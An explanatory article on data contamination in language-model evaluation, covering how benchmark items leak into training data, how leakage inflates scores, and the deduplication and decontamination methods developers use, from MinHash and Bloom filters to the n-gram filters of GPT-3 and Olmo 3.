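# Keeping evaluation of pretrained models honest: held-out tasks, deduplication and leakage from training data

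## Why a test must be unseen, and how test material enters training data

Data contamination is the presence of test material, or its equivalent, in a machine-learning model's training data. The problem is older than large language models, but they made it acute because their developers gather training text from the public internet, where researchers also publish their tests. A contaminated model can score well on a test by recalling it, and one cannot tell from the score alone whether it did.

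Test material can enter the training data at either of the two broad stages of building a language model. During pretraining, the model learns to predict each word in a very large collection of text, the pretraining corpus, from the words before it. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training then adjusts it with smaller, more selective datasets. This stage includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of requests and good responses, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training procedure reinforces the attempts that earn a reward.

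Developers compare the resulting models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic problems, and HumanEval consists of tasks that require writing short computer programs. A benchmark score is useful mainly for estimating how a model would do on new questions of the same kind. A score of 60% suggests that the model would also get about 60% of those right.

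A test works like an opinion poll. Its items are a sample from a much larger population of possible questions, and accuracy on the sample estimates accuracy on the population, provided that the model has no special connection to the sampled items. Machine learning researchers traditionally ensure this by splitting a dataset, training the model on a training split and scoring it on a separate test split. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard practice as assuming that the splits share no items and come from the same distribution.

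Once a model has trained on the test items, its score is no longer a reliable guide to how well it would answer new ones. At the extreme, a program that stores every test question with its answer scores 100% but can't answer any other question. Language models fall somewhere between that program and a student who has never seen the exam. Adding items to the test reduces random error, but if the same share of them has leaked, the bias stays the same size.

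Splitting data into training and test sets works when somebody controls what goes into the training data. A researcher with ten thousand labelled examples can keep the training and test examples in separate files, but the developer of a large language model trains it on a huge number of web pages that nobody has read through, so test examples may be among them.

Contamination is one form of leakage, a term *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses for any feature of an evaluation that lets a model use information it should not have. For example, a model that looks up the answer key online during a test benefits from leakage even if its training data contained none of the test.

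### Levels of overlap

Suppose a test includes the question "A baker fills 14 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 95 rolls before noon. How many rolls are left?" The answer is 73. Training data can overlap with this item to different degrees.

| Level | What the training data contains |
| --- | --- |
| Exact copy | The same words, apart from capitals, spacing or other formatting |
| Near-duplicate | "A baker filled 14 trays with 12 rolls each and had sold 95 by noon. How many rolls remained?" |
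| Semantic duplicate | "An orchard packs apples a dozen to the crate. From 14 full crates, 95 apples go to a school. Find the number still in store." |
| Same task, different item | "A train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes. When does it arrive?" |

Near-duplicates are common. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, compared public reinforcement learning datasets against mathematics benchmarks. They found many leaked problems that differed from the test version only in formatting, and some that were lightly rewritten.

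Semantic duplicates are harder to define. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) counts a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. In one real pair from the paper, a benchmark problem about flattening a nested list matches a training document that contains a function for the same job. The benchmark's solution uses a stack and the training document uses recursion, so the two share little text. By this standard, a version of the orchard problem with different numbers would probably still count, since a model that learns the method can work out 73 for itself. It would not count under a definition that requires the training text to give away the answer.

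Some definitions are looser still, so a contamination rate means little unless the definition is given. *DCR* (2025), which proposes a way to quantify contamination, includes content that is merely "closely related" to the benchmark. Its example pairs a test sentence naming Donald Trump as the 47th US president with a training text reporting that Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election. That seems too broad for a test of knowledge, because pretraining is meant to teach a model facts from text that it can use later.

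The train problem in the last row is not a duplicate, but training on school word problems may still raise a model's score on a test of them. Whether that counts as cheating depends on what the test is for, and the same question arises with whole held-out tasks.

### The question alone, or the question with its answer

The baker problem might appear on a homework sheet without solutions, or on a page that works it out and arrives at 73. Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, call the first case input contamination and the second input-and-label contamination. They consider a test unsuitable if its labels, meaning the correct answers, are in the corpus. They are less concerned about inputs alone, but think these could also mislead. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that when both are present, a model can memorise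 the question and answer together.

In summarisation the "label" is a piece of prose, and Dodge and colleagues found 15.49% of the reference summaries in the XSum benchmark word for word in C4, a large cleaned-up web corpus. In tests of coding agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer, the answer key is often a set of hidden checks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that on 9 of 63 tasks the model Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated rules that were in the hidden checks but not in its instructions, while its predecessor did so on 1 of 63. An automatic judge made those counts, and a model could guess some of the rules, such as the vocal ranges in a four-part chorale, which any harmony textbook supplies.

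Many audits search the training data only for the question. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a search tool for very large corpora, checks question text because an answer such as a number or an option letter is too short to identify an item. That is sensible, but the resulting contamination rate does not measure how often the answer leaked too.

*Benchleaking* gave each of four public base models a few solved examples and a test question, let the model keep writing after its answer, and compared the continuation with the other items in the test set. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 89.0% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test, and 85.4% of the questions along with their options and correct answer. On HellaSwag, which asks for the right ending to a short passage, the same model reproduced 3.4% of the passages and no full set of endings.

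### Routes into training data

Test material can enter training data most directly through the benchmark's own file. Researchers upload benchmarks to code repositories and dataset hosts, and a crawler that collects the file collects the answers too. In 2021 Dodge and colleagues found no answers in C4 that had arrived this way, but *Benchleaking* reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of HumanEval's problems with their reference solutions, including a typing error in the original. The model also often continued through the problems in the order of the test file. A model is unlikely to learn that order from scattered web pages, so its training data probably contained the file or a complete copy. The output cannot show whether a crawler or a person put it there. The HumanEval figure for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base was 9.1%, so a modern base model can have this problem to a much smaller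 degree.

Other web pages quote or solve test items. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, point out that new benchmarks are hard to exclude because they quickly spread through repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, ran web searches for 513 MMLU questions. For 13.8% of them, the top results contained a good part of the question's wording together with the correct answer. They regard this figure as a lower bound on web exposure because the search missed paraphrases. The figure is weaker evidence about any one model, because a short answer can appear in a search result by chance and a page on the web today may never have been in that model's training corpus.

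Benchmark builders sometimes write test items around film reviews, news stories or encyclopedia articles that are already in the training corpus. According to Ravaut and colleagues, OpenAI's contamination check for GPT-3 flagged nearly all of QuAC and SQuAD 2.0, two reading tests that draw on Wikipedia. Such figures overstate the problem, because a model gains little from having already seen text that the test gives it anyway. In QNLI, for example, a model must decide whether a Wikipedia sentence contains the answer to a question, and Dodge and colleagues found 53.6% of the sentences in C4 but only 1.8% of the questions.

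Test material enters post-training data by a different route. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a project of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, traced the ancestry of 70 well-regarded public datasets and found that most new ones rework older ones, by rewriting problems, merging collections or having a stronger model supply the answers. A benchmark included in one dataset therefore passes into the datasets built from it. For Omni-MATH, a test of olympiad mathematics, *Tracing the Roots* (2026) reports leakage rates of 79.48% and 57.97% in two public tuning sets that included the test directly, and 37.95% in a third set that included those two. Huang and colleagues checked public reinforcement-learning data against 14 mathematics benchmarks and counted 36,148 leaked instances.

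Even careful teams can miss test material in their training data. The Olmo 3 team filtered the model's fully open training data against benchmarks, but Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, in one of the model's reinforcement-learning datasets. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

Test material can also enter through synthetic data, meaning training text that a model writes, and this route is harder to see. The best-documented accident involved Soofi S, a German–English model. Its developers wanted paraphrased versions of the training splits of 25 standard benchmarks. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has no training split, but its publishers had released the whole test as a single split with the default label "train". The developers' software selected splits by name, so it included the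 test questions, which the pipeline then paraphrased and translated into German. Three other benchmarks entered through the same mistake. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that outside readers of the published dataset noticed the problem, which the developers' own monitoring had missed. The model's score on GPQA's hardest subset had risen from 32.3 to 43.4 during the last phase of pretraining, but the rise was gradual, and its HumanEval score rose by 18.3 points over the same period.

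A developer can also bring test material into its training data without handling a benchmark, by training on another model's outputs, which is called distillation. If the teacher model has memorised test items, its outputs may include those items or their solutions. This is plausible because models in *Benchleaking* recited test questions that nobody had asked for, but those recitations do not show how often it happens. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists distilled samples among what can remain after a developer has removed every exact copy, along with paraphrases, fragments of solutions and records of discussions.

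### What leaked items do to a score

Developers often report contamination as a share of the training data, which is usually tiny, but the score depends on the share of the test that leaked. *FLUX* (2026) reports that a text-matching tool flagged 243 of about 62 million documents, a rate it calls negligible, yet those documents overlapped with 517 test items, 322 of them from MMLU. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that Nvidia removed 20,671 samples from its post-training data, about 0.09% of the total, and that these matched 6.0% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks it checked.

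The effect is a weighted average. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy on unseen items, *c* the share of test items that leaked, and *m* its accuracy on the leaked ones. If the leaked items are otherwise as hard as the rest, then

reported score = (1 − *c*) × *a* + *c* × *m*

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60%, but 10% of the test items leaked into its training data and it answers those with 95% accuracy. Its reported score is then 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 95 = 63.5%, which is 3.5 points too high. In general, the inflation is *c* × (*m* − *a*), where *c* is the leaked share of the test, *m* is the accuracy on leaked items and *a* is the true accuracy. With the same accuracies, a 6% leak would add 2.1 points, and 29 leaked items in a test of 1,000 would add about one point. A stronger model gains less because it would have answered more of the leaked items correctly anyway. At a true accuracy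 of 85%, a 10% leak adds one point.

Gaps of this size determine rankings. In the evaluation of Soofi S, the model averaged 77.3 on the English benchmarks, against 77.8 for one rival and 76.7 for another. Leakage distorts such comparisons because it raises some models' scores more than others. *Benchleaking* recomputed the average scores of its four base models over 20 benchmarks, counting as wrong every item that a model had recited. Hy3-preview-Base fell from 79.86 to 78.55, while MiMo-V2.5-Base fell from 80.01 to 75.03. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base dropped from first place, with 85.17, to last, with 68.55.

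The corrected scores show that the original order depended heavily on items the models could reproduce from memory, but they are not estimates of true ability. In the worked example, the same rule would give 54%, six points below the true figure, because it removes credit for items the model could have solved unaided. It also leaves full credit for leaked items that the model happened not to recite.

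Ravaut and colleagues reckon that a difference of a few percentage points on a popular benchmark could be worth tens of millions of dollars in business and fundraising. Inflated scores can also mislead the developer who produced them. Nvidia's engineers, like others, use benchmarks during training to decide which version of a model to keep, and they warn in their report that contamination can lead them to keep a worse one.

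## Removing duplicates from a training corpus

Web text contains many duplicates. Thousands of pages carry the same licence terms, news sites print the same agency report, and monthly crawls collect many pages again. Developers deduplicate a pretraining corpus by searching it for repeated or nearly repeated text and deleting the surplus copies. They do this mainly because repeats waste computing time during training, skew the data towards whatever people copy most, and make a model more likely to memorise the repeated text.

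Deduplication compares the corpus with itself, not with any benchmark. A perfect deduplicator leaves one copy of the baker problem in the corpus, whether it started with ten copies or one. Fewer copies probably mean weaker memorisation, but the problem has still leaked, and removing it takes a separate search for benchmark items.

Deduplication does protect the validation split, a small random sample of the corpus that developers set aside to measure how well the model predicts it. Suppose they hold out 1% of the documents. If a document occurs twice and one copy lands in the validation split, the other has a 99% chance of being in the training data. The share of validation documents that have leaked is therefore almost as large as the share of corpus documents that have a duplicate. Deduplicating each side separately after the split doesn't help, because the two copies are on different sides.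 Developers have to deduplicate before splitting the corpus or compare the two sides directly.

### What duplicates do to measured performance

In the founding study of this problem, *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) examined four standard datasets, including C4, whose creators had already removed some duplicates. One 61-word sentence of garbled advice about wedding design still occurred 61,036 times in C4's training split and 61 times in its validation split. Near-duplicates of training documents made up 4.6% of the validation examples in C4, 4.9% in the One Billion Word benchmark and 14.4% in RealNews, a news corpus, but only 0.7% in Wiki-40B, a corpus of Wikipedia articles.

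The usual score on a validation split is perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next token (a word or piece of a word). A perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Lee and colleagues rescored Transformer-XL, a model already trained on the One Billion Word benchmark. Its perplexity was 21.8 on the whole validation set, 10.1 on the examples with near-duplicates in the training data, and 23.6 on those without. The overall perplexity was thus about 8% lower than the perplexity on unseen text.

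That comparison alone does not prove that leakage caused the gap, since frequently copied text may be easier to predict. In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions. All the models did about equally well on unique validation examples, but those trained on deduplicated data had much higher perplexity on the examples with duplicates in the original training split. The validation examples were the same for every model, so the difference must come from training on their copies.

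Deduplication also cut memorised output about tenfold. The researchers had 1.5-billion-parameter models write 100,000 texts without a prompt and measured the share of tokens that belonged to a 50-token passage copied exactly from the training data. After one pass through the data, this share was 1.9% for the model trained on the original C4, and 0.19% and 0.14% for the two trained on deduplicated versions.

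### Exact hashing

The least compute-intensive way to find duplicates is to calculate a hash of each document, a number that depends on every character in it, and keep one document per hash. Identical documents always have the same hash, and different documents almost never do if the hashes are long enough. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes a fully open language model, reports that exact deduplication removed about 17% of its corpus and left 40.2 billion documents.

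Exact matching misses any copy that has changed at all. Lee and colleagues found a sentence that remained twice in the One Billion Word benchmark because one version had an extra comma. RealNews's creators hashed only the first 100 characters of each article so that edits further down wouldn't hide a duplicate. But one copy of a Reuters report about motorcycles stayed in because it opened with a photo caption, which changed its hash.

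### Suffix arrays

Two pages can also share a long passage and differ everywhere else. To find such passages, a program joins all the documents into one sequence and sorts every position in it by the text that starts there. The sorted list of positions is a suffix array. For the word "banana", the sorted endings are *a*, *ana*, *anana*, *banana*, *na* and *nana*, and the repeated "ana" begins two neighbouring entries. Repeated passages in a corpus are sorted next to each other in the same way, so a single scan of the list finds them all.

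Lee and colleagues deleted repeated passages of at least 50 tokens, which removed 7.2% of the tokens in C4. Matches shorter than 10 tokens are common in ordinary language. They found no false alarms among the 25-token matches they read, and doubled that length to be cautious. The method misses shorter passages and templates in which a name or date changes every few words. The baker question has only 20 words, so the method would miss even an exact copy unless the text around it was repeated too.

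Suffix arrays also take a lot of space. The array for C4, a 350-gigabyte corpus, took up 1.5 terabytes. Developers of larger corpora therefore often split the data into parts, called shards, and deduplicate each one separately. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, point out that this misses duplicates in different shards. If documents are assigned at random to 100 shards, two copies of a passage from different documents end up in the same shard only 1% of the time.

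### MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing

MinHash finds whole documents that overlap heavily. It treats a document as the set of its n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens, often five. The Jaccard similarity *s* of two documents *A* and *B* is the number of n-grams they share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them:

*s* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Changing one word in the middle of a 500-word page replaces 5 of its 496 five-word runs, so the old and new versions share 491 of their 501 different runs, a similarity of 0.98. An edit lowers the similarity much more in a short text. The baker question and its near-duplicate ("A baker filled 14 trays…") share only 3 of their 28 different runs, a similarity of 0.11, even though a reader would recognize them as the same problem.

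Computing *s* for every pair is impractical for a billion documents, which form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs. MinHash estimates *s* from much shorter records. A hash function gives every n-gram a number, in effect at random, and the program stores the smallest number for each document. The n-gram with the smallest number in the two documents combined is equally likely to be any n-gram in *A* ∪ *B*. The stored numbers agree exactly when that n-gram occurs in both documents, which happens with probability *s*.

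The program repeats this with many hash functions, which gives each document a list of stored numbers. Locality-sensitive hashing then divides the list into *b* bands of *r* numbers each. Two documents become a candidate pair if they agree on every number in at least one band. Treating the hash functions as independent, the probability of that follows in four steps:

- the documents agree on a whole band with probability *s*ʳ;
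- they disagree somewhere in that band with probability 1 − *s*ʳ;
- they disagree somewhere in every band with probability (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ;
- they agree on at least one band with probability 1 − (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ.

Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 (their paper swaps the letters *b* and *r*). For a pair with *s* = 0.8, *s*²⁰ is 0.0115, and the probability of catching the pair is 1 − (1 − 0.0115)⁴⁵⁰, or 99.5%. This probability falls to 30% at *s* = 0.7 and to 0.04% at *s* = 0.5, so the procedure works almost like a threshold. The researchers then kept only the candidate pairs whose true Jaccard similarity and edit similarity were both above 0.8. Edit similarity measures how little one text must change to become the other. They grouped the confirmed pairs into clusters of similar documents.

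This takes 9,000 hashes per document, and later pipelines use far fewer. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, a large comparison of ways to build training data, chose 93 bands of 15 to imitate the original curve at a sixth of the cost. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a pipeline for multilingual data, uses 14 bands of 8. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which adapts a model to manufacturing text, uses 20 bands of 20. The formula gives these chances of catching a pair:

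| Pipeline | Bands × hashes | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.7 | *s* = 0.8 | *s* = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues | 450 × 20 | 0.04% | 30% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| Li and colleagues | 93 × 15 | 0.3% | 36% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| *Mix, MinHash, and Match* | 14 × 8 | 5% | 56% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| *ManufactuBERT* | 20 × 20 | 0.002% | 2% | 21% | 93% |

Readers learn little from the statement that a team "deduplicated with MinHash" unless they also know the settings. The first pipeline has a 99.5% chance of catching a pair with a similarity of 0.8, while the last has a 21% chance, although *ManufactuBERT* follows MinHash with a second method that may catch the rest.

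Whatever the settings, MinHash misses a short text copied into a long one. If a 3,000-word page quotes a 300-word article in full, their similarity is only about 0.1. MinHash also misses translations and thorough rewrites, which share few n-grams with the original.

### Bloom filters

A Bloom filter is a compact record of which n-grams have already occurred. It consists of *m* bits, all 0 at first. To record an n-gram, the program computes *k* hashes of it, each of which points to one bit, and sets those bits to 1. To look up an n-gram, it checks the same *k* bits. If any of them is 0, the n-gram is new. If all are 1, the n-gram has probably occurred before, though other n-grams may have set those bits by coincidence. After *n* entries, the probability ε of such a false positive is

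ε = (1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))ᵏ

and the best number of hashes is *k* = −ln ε / ln 2. A false-positive rate of 1% takes about 7 hashes and just under 10 bits per n-gram.

Li and colleagues used a Bloom filter to delete repeated paragraphs and documents in one pass. Their program reads the corpus in order and breaks each paragraph into runs of 13 tokens. If the filter already contains more than 80% of a paragraph's runs, the program deletes the paragraph. Otherwise it adds the new runs to the filter. If more than 80% of the runs in a whole document have occurred before, the program deletes the document. The filter's false positives do little harm under this rule. For a text with 100 runs, 60 of which had actually occurred before, Li and colleagues put the chance of a wrongful deletion below one in 100 million.

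This procedure compares a document with everything read so far, whereas MinHash compares it with one other document at a time. The procedure can therefore delete a page patched together from ten others, even if the page closely resembles none of them. It would also delete a second copy of the baker question from an otherwise new page if the question were on its own line. However, it keeps paragraphs of fewer than 13 tokens unless it deletes the whole document, and changing one word in every 13 makes every 13-token run look new.

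The developer must also fix the size of the Bloom filter in advance. In *PUFFER*, Yang, Aldape and Millidge (2026) tested a Bloom-filter version of MinHash and found that it deleted more and more unique documents once the corpus outgrew the planned size. Their own system stores the hashed bands in sorted files instead. The AI company Zyphra has used it on more than 30 billion documents, checking each new batch for duplicates within the batch and against all earlier batches.

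### Embedding clusters

None of these methods detects texts that express the same content in different words. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes for texts or images. Items with similar content tend to have similar embeddings. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings, treated as vectors, are in direction, and it equals 1 when their directions are identical.

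SemDeDup embeds every item and sorts the embeddings into *k* clusters. Within each cluster, it compares all pairs and treats those above a chosen cosine similarity as duplicates. From each group of duplicates, it keeps the item least similar to the cluster's centre. Clustering reduces the number of comparisons for *n* items from about *n*² to about *n*²/*k*. For the 440 million image-caption pairs in one version of the LAION dataset, using 50,000 clusters reduced the number of comparisons by a factor of roughly 50,000.

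Abbas and colleagues removed half of those pairs, and a model trained on the rest lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. One cluster held about 307,000 copies of the flag of the European Union. On C4, their method, SemDeDup, gave an efficiency gain of 15%. Other developers have since used SemDeDup or similar methods on very different data. *ManufactuBERT* removed about 80% of its documents with MinHash and SemDeDup together, and Nvidia removed about 30% of its training video with a method similar to SemDeDup, according to *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025).

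SemDeDup misses duplicates that fall into different clusters. It can also delete too much, since two pages on the same subject may have very similar embeddings and still contain different facts. *CuraWeb* (2026), a pipeline for web data, runs n-gram deduplication first. It then uses a weighted vote instead of a fixed cutoff to decide borderline cases, which have similarities between 0.90 and 1.00.

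Semantic duplicates may matter more as models and corpora grow. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, embedded 192 million documents from an already deduplicated corpus and measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. Similarity rose smoothly with sample size up to about a million documents, but much faster above ten million. They also compared how training on a document and on its translation would change a model's weights. The two changes had little in common in weak models, but in stronger models they were clearly more alike than for unrelated documents. A validation document whose translation is in the training data may therefore be less new to a strong model than to a weak one. The evidence that semantic duplicates hurt training is less direct, because the training experiments used exact repeats in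 their place and only small models, of up to 344 million parameters.

### What current pipelines leave in

Before *DataComp-LM*, a common pipeline ran MinHash on whole documents and then suffix arrays on the remaining text. In that paper, Li and colleagues tested whether both steps were necessary by training 1.4-billion-parameter models on data deduplicated in different ways. They scored the models on 22 tasks, on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect accuracy).

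| Deduplication | Tokens removed | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 24.7 |
| Exact hashing | 13% | 26.0 |
| MinHash | 18% | 25.6 |
| Exact hashing and MinHash | 24% | 25.0 |
| Suffix array | 33% | 26.6 |
| Bloom filter | 26% | 26.8 |
| Exact hashing, MinHash and suffix array | 41% | 26.8 |

Exact hashing and MinHash together scored lower than either alone, so differences of about a point may be noise. The Bloom filter still did as well as the three-step pipeline and kept more text. With 7-billion-parameter models and twice the usual training data, the filter scored 45.3 and MinHash with suffix arrays scored 45.5. Li and colleagues chose the filter for their final corpus, DCLM-Baseline, because it was easier to run on very large datasets. They ran it on 100 separate shards.

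Li and colleagues then ran a MinHash search across all 3.2 billion documents of the finished corpus and found that it would have removed 85% of them as near-duplicates. To explain why models trained on the corpus had done well anyway, they suggest that only very heavy repetition does damage, or that strict deduplication throws out many good pages. But the corpus is a poor source of validation data. If 85% of the documents are surplus near-duplicates, at least that share of a random validation sample has a near-duplicate elsewhere in the corpus, and nearly always in the training part.

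Later work goes further in deliberately keeping some duplicates. Wang and colleagues, who work on Tencent's Hunyuan models, started from FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus whose builders had deduplicated each crawl separately. Applying MinHash across the whole corpus cut it from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion, but lowered the average score of a model trained on it from 51.9 to 51.5. Also removing repeated passages, keeping one copy of each, raised the average to 52.1. The best results, about 52.9, came from a rule that keeps more copies of short or rare passages. The differences are small, and each model was trained on only 295 billion tokens, so none needed more than one pass through its corpus.

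That rule leaves about a dozen copies of a short passage that occurs 33 times. It also doesn't remove any repeated stretch of fewer than 100 characters. The baker question has 98 characters, so it would stay on every page where the surrounding text was new.

MinHash remains the dominant method for pretraining corpora, according to *Merlin* (2026), which proposes an exact method for a different purpose. Some developers use MinHash to control repetition rather than eliminate it. The *K2-V2* team removed near-duplicates across its whole corpus and then repeated selected documents. A team that works this way must draw its validation split after removing duplicates and before repeating documents.

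Even after deduplication, the held-out split should be checked for overlap with the training data. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, deduplicated 298,102 Polish documents from 1800 to 1918 using MinHash with 8 bands of 8 hashes and a threshold of 0.8, then held out 1% at random. For each held-out document, Kocur measured the share of its five-word runs that appeared anywhere in the training data. The share was at least 90% for 51 of the 2,944 documents. Some of these were newspaper issues that a library had catalogued twice, and their scans had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.75, just below the deduplication threshold. Kocur moved every document with a share of 50% or more back into the training data and repeated the measurement until none remained, which took three rounds and returned 180 documents. The check still can't detect a second edition with different spelling, because the two editions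 share too few five-word runs.

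## Searching training data for test items

Decontamination means removing training data that matches items in chosen benchmarks. Unlike deduplication, it compares the corpus with the tests, and most developers do it by looking for runs of text that appear in both.

A typical program first normalises the text by converting it to lower case and removing punctuation and extra spaces, so that formatting doesn't hide a match. It then cuts the text into n-grams. The baker question has 20 words, so it gives eight overlapping 13-word n-grams, the first of which is "a baker fills 14 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 95 rolls". The program indexes the n-grams from every test item, then reads through the training data and looks up each n-gram it finds there. When a document contains matches, the program scores how much of the test item the document contains. If the score reaches a threshold, it deletes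 the document or just the matching passage.

Developers usually index the tests because these are small enough to fit in a computer's memory. *Infini-gram mini* indexes the training data instead. It indexed 83 terabytes of web text in 99 days on one machine and found up to 74.2% of GSM8K in web crawls. With such an index, researchers can look up a benchmark published later without reading the whole corpus again.

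Researchers can use such a search to filter the training data or to flag test items. Filtering removes matching text before training, so the model never sees it. Flagging usually happens after training and changes only the test: researchers mark the matching items and compare the model's scores with and without them. Filtering protects only the benchmarks that a developer thought to include, whereas flagging also works for later ones, as long as somebody still has the training data. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, tried both after a 13-gram search, testing whether their results changed when they removed the matching benchmark items or the matching training documents.

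### Published rules

Rules differ in how long a match must be and how much of an item must match. OpenAI described GPT-3's rule in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), and Ravaut and colleagues collected the others in this table.

| Model | Year | What the rule looks for | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | Share of a benchmark's 8-word runs that occur in the training data | Flagging |
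| GPT-3 | 2020 | Any shared run of 13 words (8 to 13 when flagging) | Both |
| PaLM | 2022 | At least 70% of an item's 8-grams | Flagging |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Any shared run of 50 characters | Flagging |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | Share of an item's tokens in matching runs of more than 10 tokens, where up to four positions may differ | Flagging |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | Share of an item's tokens in matching runs of 8 tokens, with a cut-off based on its effect on scores | Flagging |
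| Qwen2.5-Coder | 2024 | Any shared run of 10 words | Filtering |

These rules can give different results for the same item. Suppose a test includes the baker question and the training data contains one of the two texts below. The question has 13 runs of eight words, so at least ten of them must match under PaLM's rule.

| Text in the training data | Longest shared run | Shared 8-word runs | GPT-3's 13-word rule | PaLM's 70% rule |
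| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "A baker fills 14 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 95 rolls before lunch. How many does she have left?" | 14 words | 7 of 13 (54%) | Match | No match |
| "A baker fills 14 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 95 rolls for $2 apiece. How much does she earn?" | 13 words | 6 of 13 (46%) | Match | No match |

The version with "before lunch" is a leak, since its answer is still 73. The version about earnings is a different problem, with the answer $190. GPT-3's rule flags both texts and PaLM's rule flags neither, so each rule is wrong about one of them. The two texts share almost the same amount of wording with the test item, so only a very precise threshold could separate them, and it would probably fail on another pair.

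GPT-3's rule is also easy to evade by accident. Changing any one of the six words in "rolls each and sells 95 rolls" leaves no run of 13 words intact. Llama 2's rule would still match the whole question, because only one word differs. The looser rewrite from the first section ("A baker filled 14 trays…") shares at most seven consecutive words with the original, so it escapes every rule that requires a run of eight.

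### GPT-3's filter and its bug

OpenAI tried to filter GPT-3's training data against every benchmark it planned to use. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the program at first deleted a whole document for a single 13-word match. An entire book would be deleted if a test used a Wikipedia article that quoted one line from the book. OpenAI therefore changed the program to cut only the matching text and a 200-character window around it. The program then discarded any remaining piece shorter than 200 characters, and it deleted the whole document only if the cuts had split it into more than ten pieces.

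The program also ignored any 13-word run that appeared in more than ten training documents, because most such runs were legal boilerplate or familiar phrases. It would therefore miss a test question copied onto a dozen web pages, even though a model is more likely to memorise that question than one that occurs once.

A bug then made the filter fail on long documents such as books. OpenAI found the bug during a later check for overlaps, when retraining the model would have cost too much, so it had to rely on flagging test items. For each benchmark, it chose an n-gram length such that about 95% of the items were at least that long, with a minimum of 8 words and a maximum of 13 for ordinary text. It flagged every item that shared at least one n-gram of that length with the training data.

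When OpenAI searched GPT-3's training corpus for benchmark items, a quarter of the benchmarks had more than half of their items flagged. Four language-modelling benchmarks drawn from Wikipedia, along with the Children's Book Test, were almost entirely in the corpus, and OpenAI left their results out of the paper. The counts somewhat overstate how many items GPT-3 was trained on, because OpenAI searched the full corpus but used only 40% of the filtered web documents in training.

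### The filters of Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon

Some newer filters treat the parts of a test item differently. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool called decon, which splits each item into a question, an answer and, for reading tests, the passage the question is about.

To save time, decon samples n-grams from a training document at regular intervals instead of looking up every one. When an n-gram matches, the program extends the match in both directions. It tolerates small edits, but drops a test item from consideration after 11 misses. It then calculates how much of the question it has found:

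*O* = (total idf of the question's n-grams found in the training text) / (total idf of all the question's n-grams)

Here idf (inverse document frequency) is a weight that is larger for rarer n-grams, so a stock phrase such as "which of the following is true" adds little to *O*, while "fills 14 trays with 12" adds a lot. An overlap of 1 means the training text contains all of the question's n-grams. Short questions have to match more closely than long ones, because a short match is more likely to be a coincidence. The formula printed for this adjustment does the opposite by lowering the scores of long questions, but the intention is clear from the accompanying text.

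The final score combines the scores for the question, answer and passage. If an item has all three, the question counts for 70%, the answer for 20% and the passage for 10%. If there is no passage, the question counts for 75% and the answer for 25%. The program adjusts these weights according to the length of each part.

The Olmo team arrived at this design after some failures. Its first version did not remove material from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, because of a preprocessing error. Such errors are easy to overlook because when a filter misses a benchmark, its results show no contamination. The first version also mishandled DROP, which asks short questions about a long passage. For multiple-choice tests, the team got fewer false matches once it compared the full text of the answers instead of the labels A to D.

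Ettinger and colleagues focused on midtraining, a late phase of pretraining on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. Much of the test material they found was in existing public datasets, including Flan, a collection of benchmark tasks rewritten as instructions. Some of these datasets contained complete validation or test splits.

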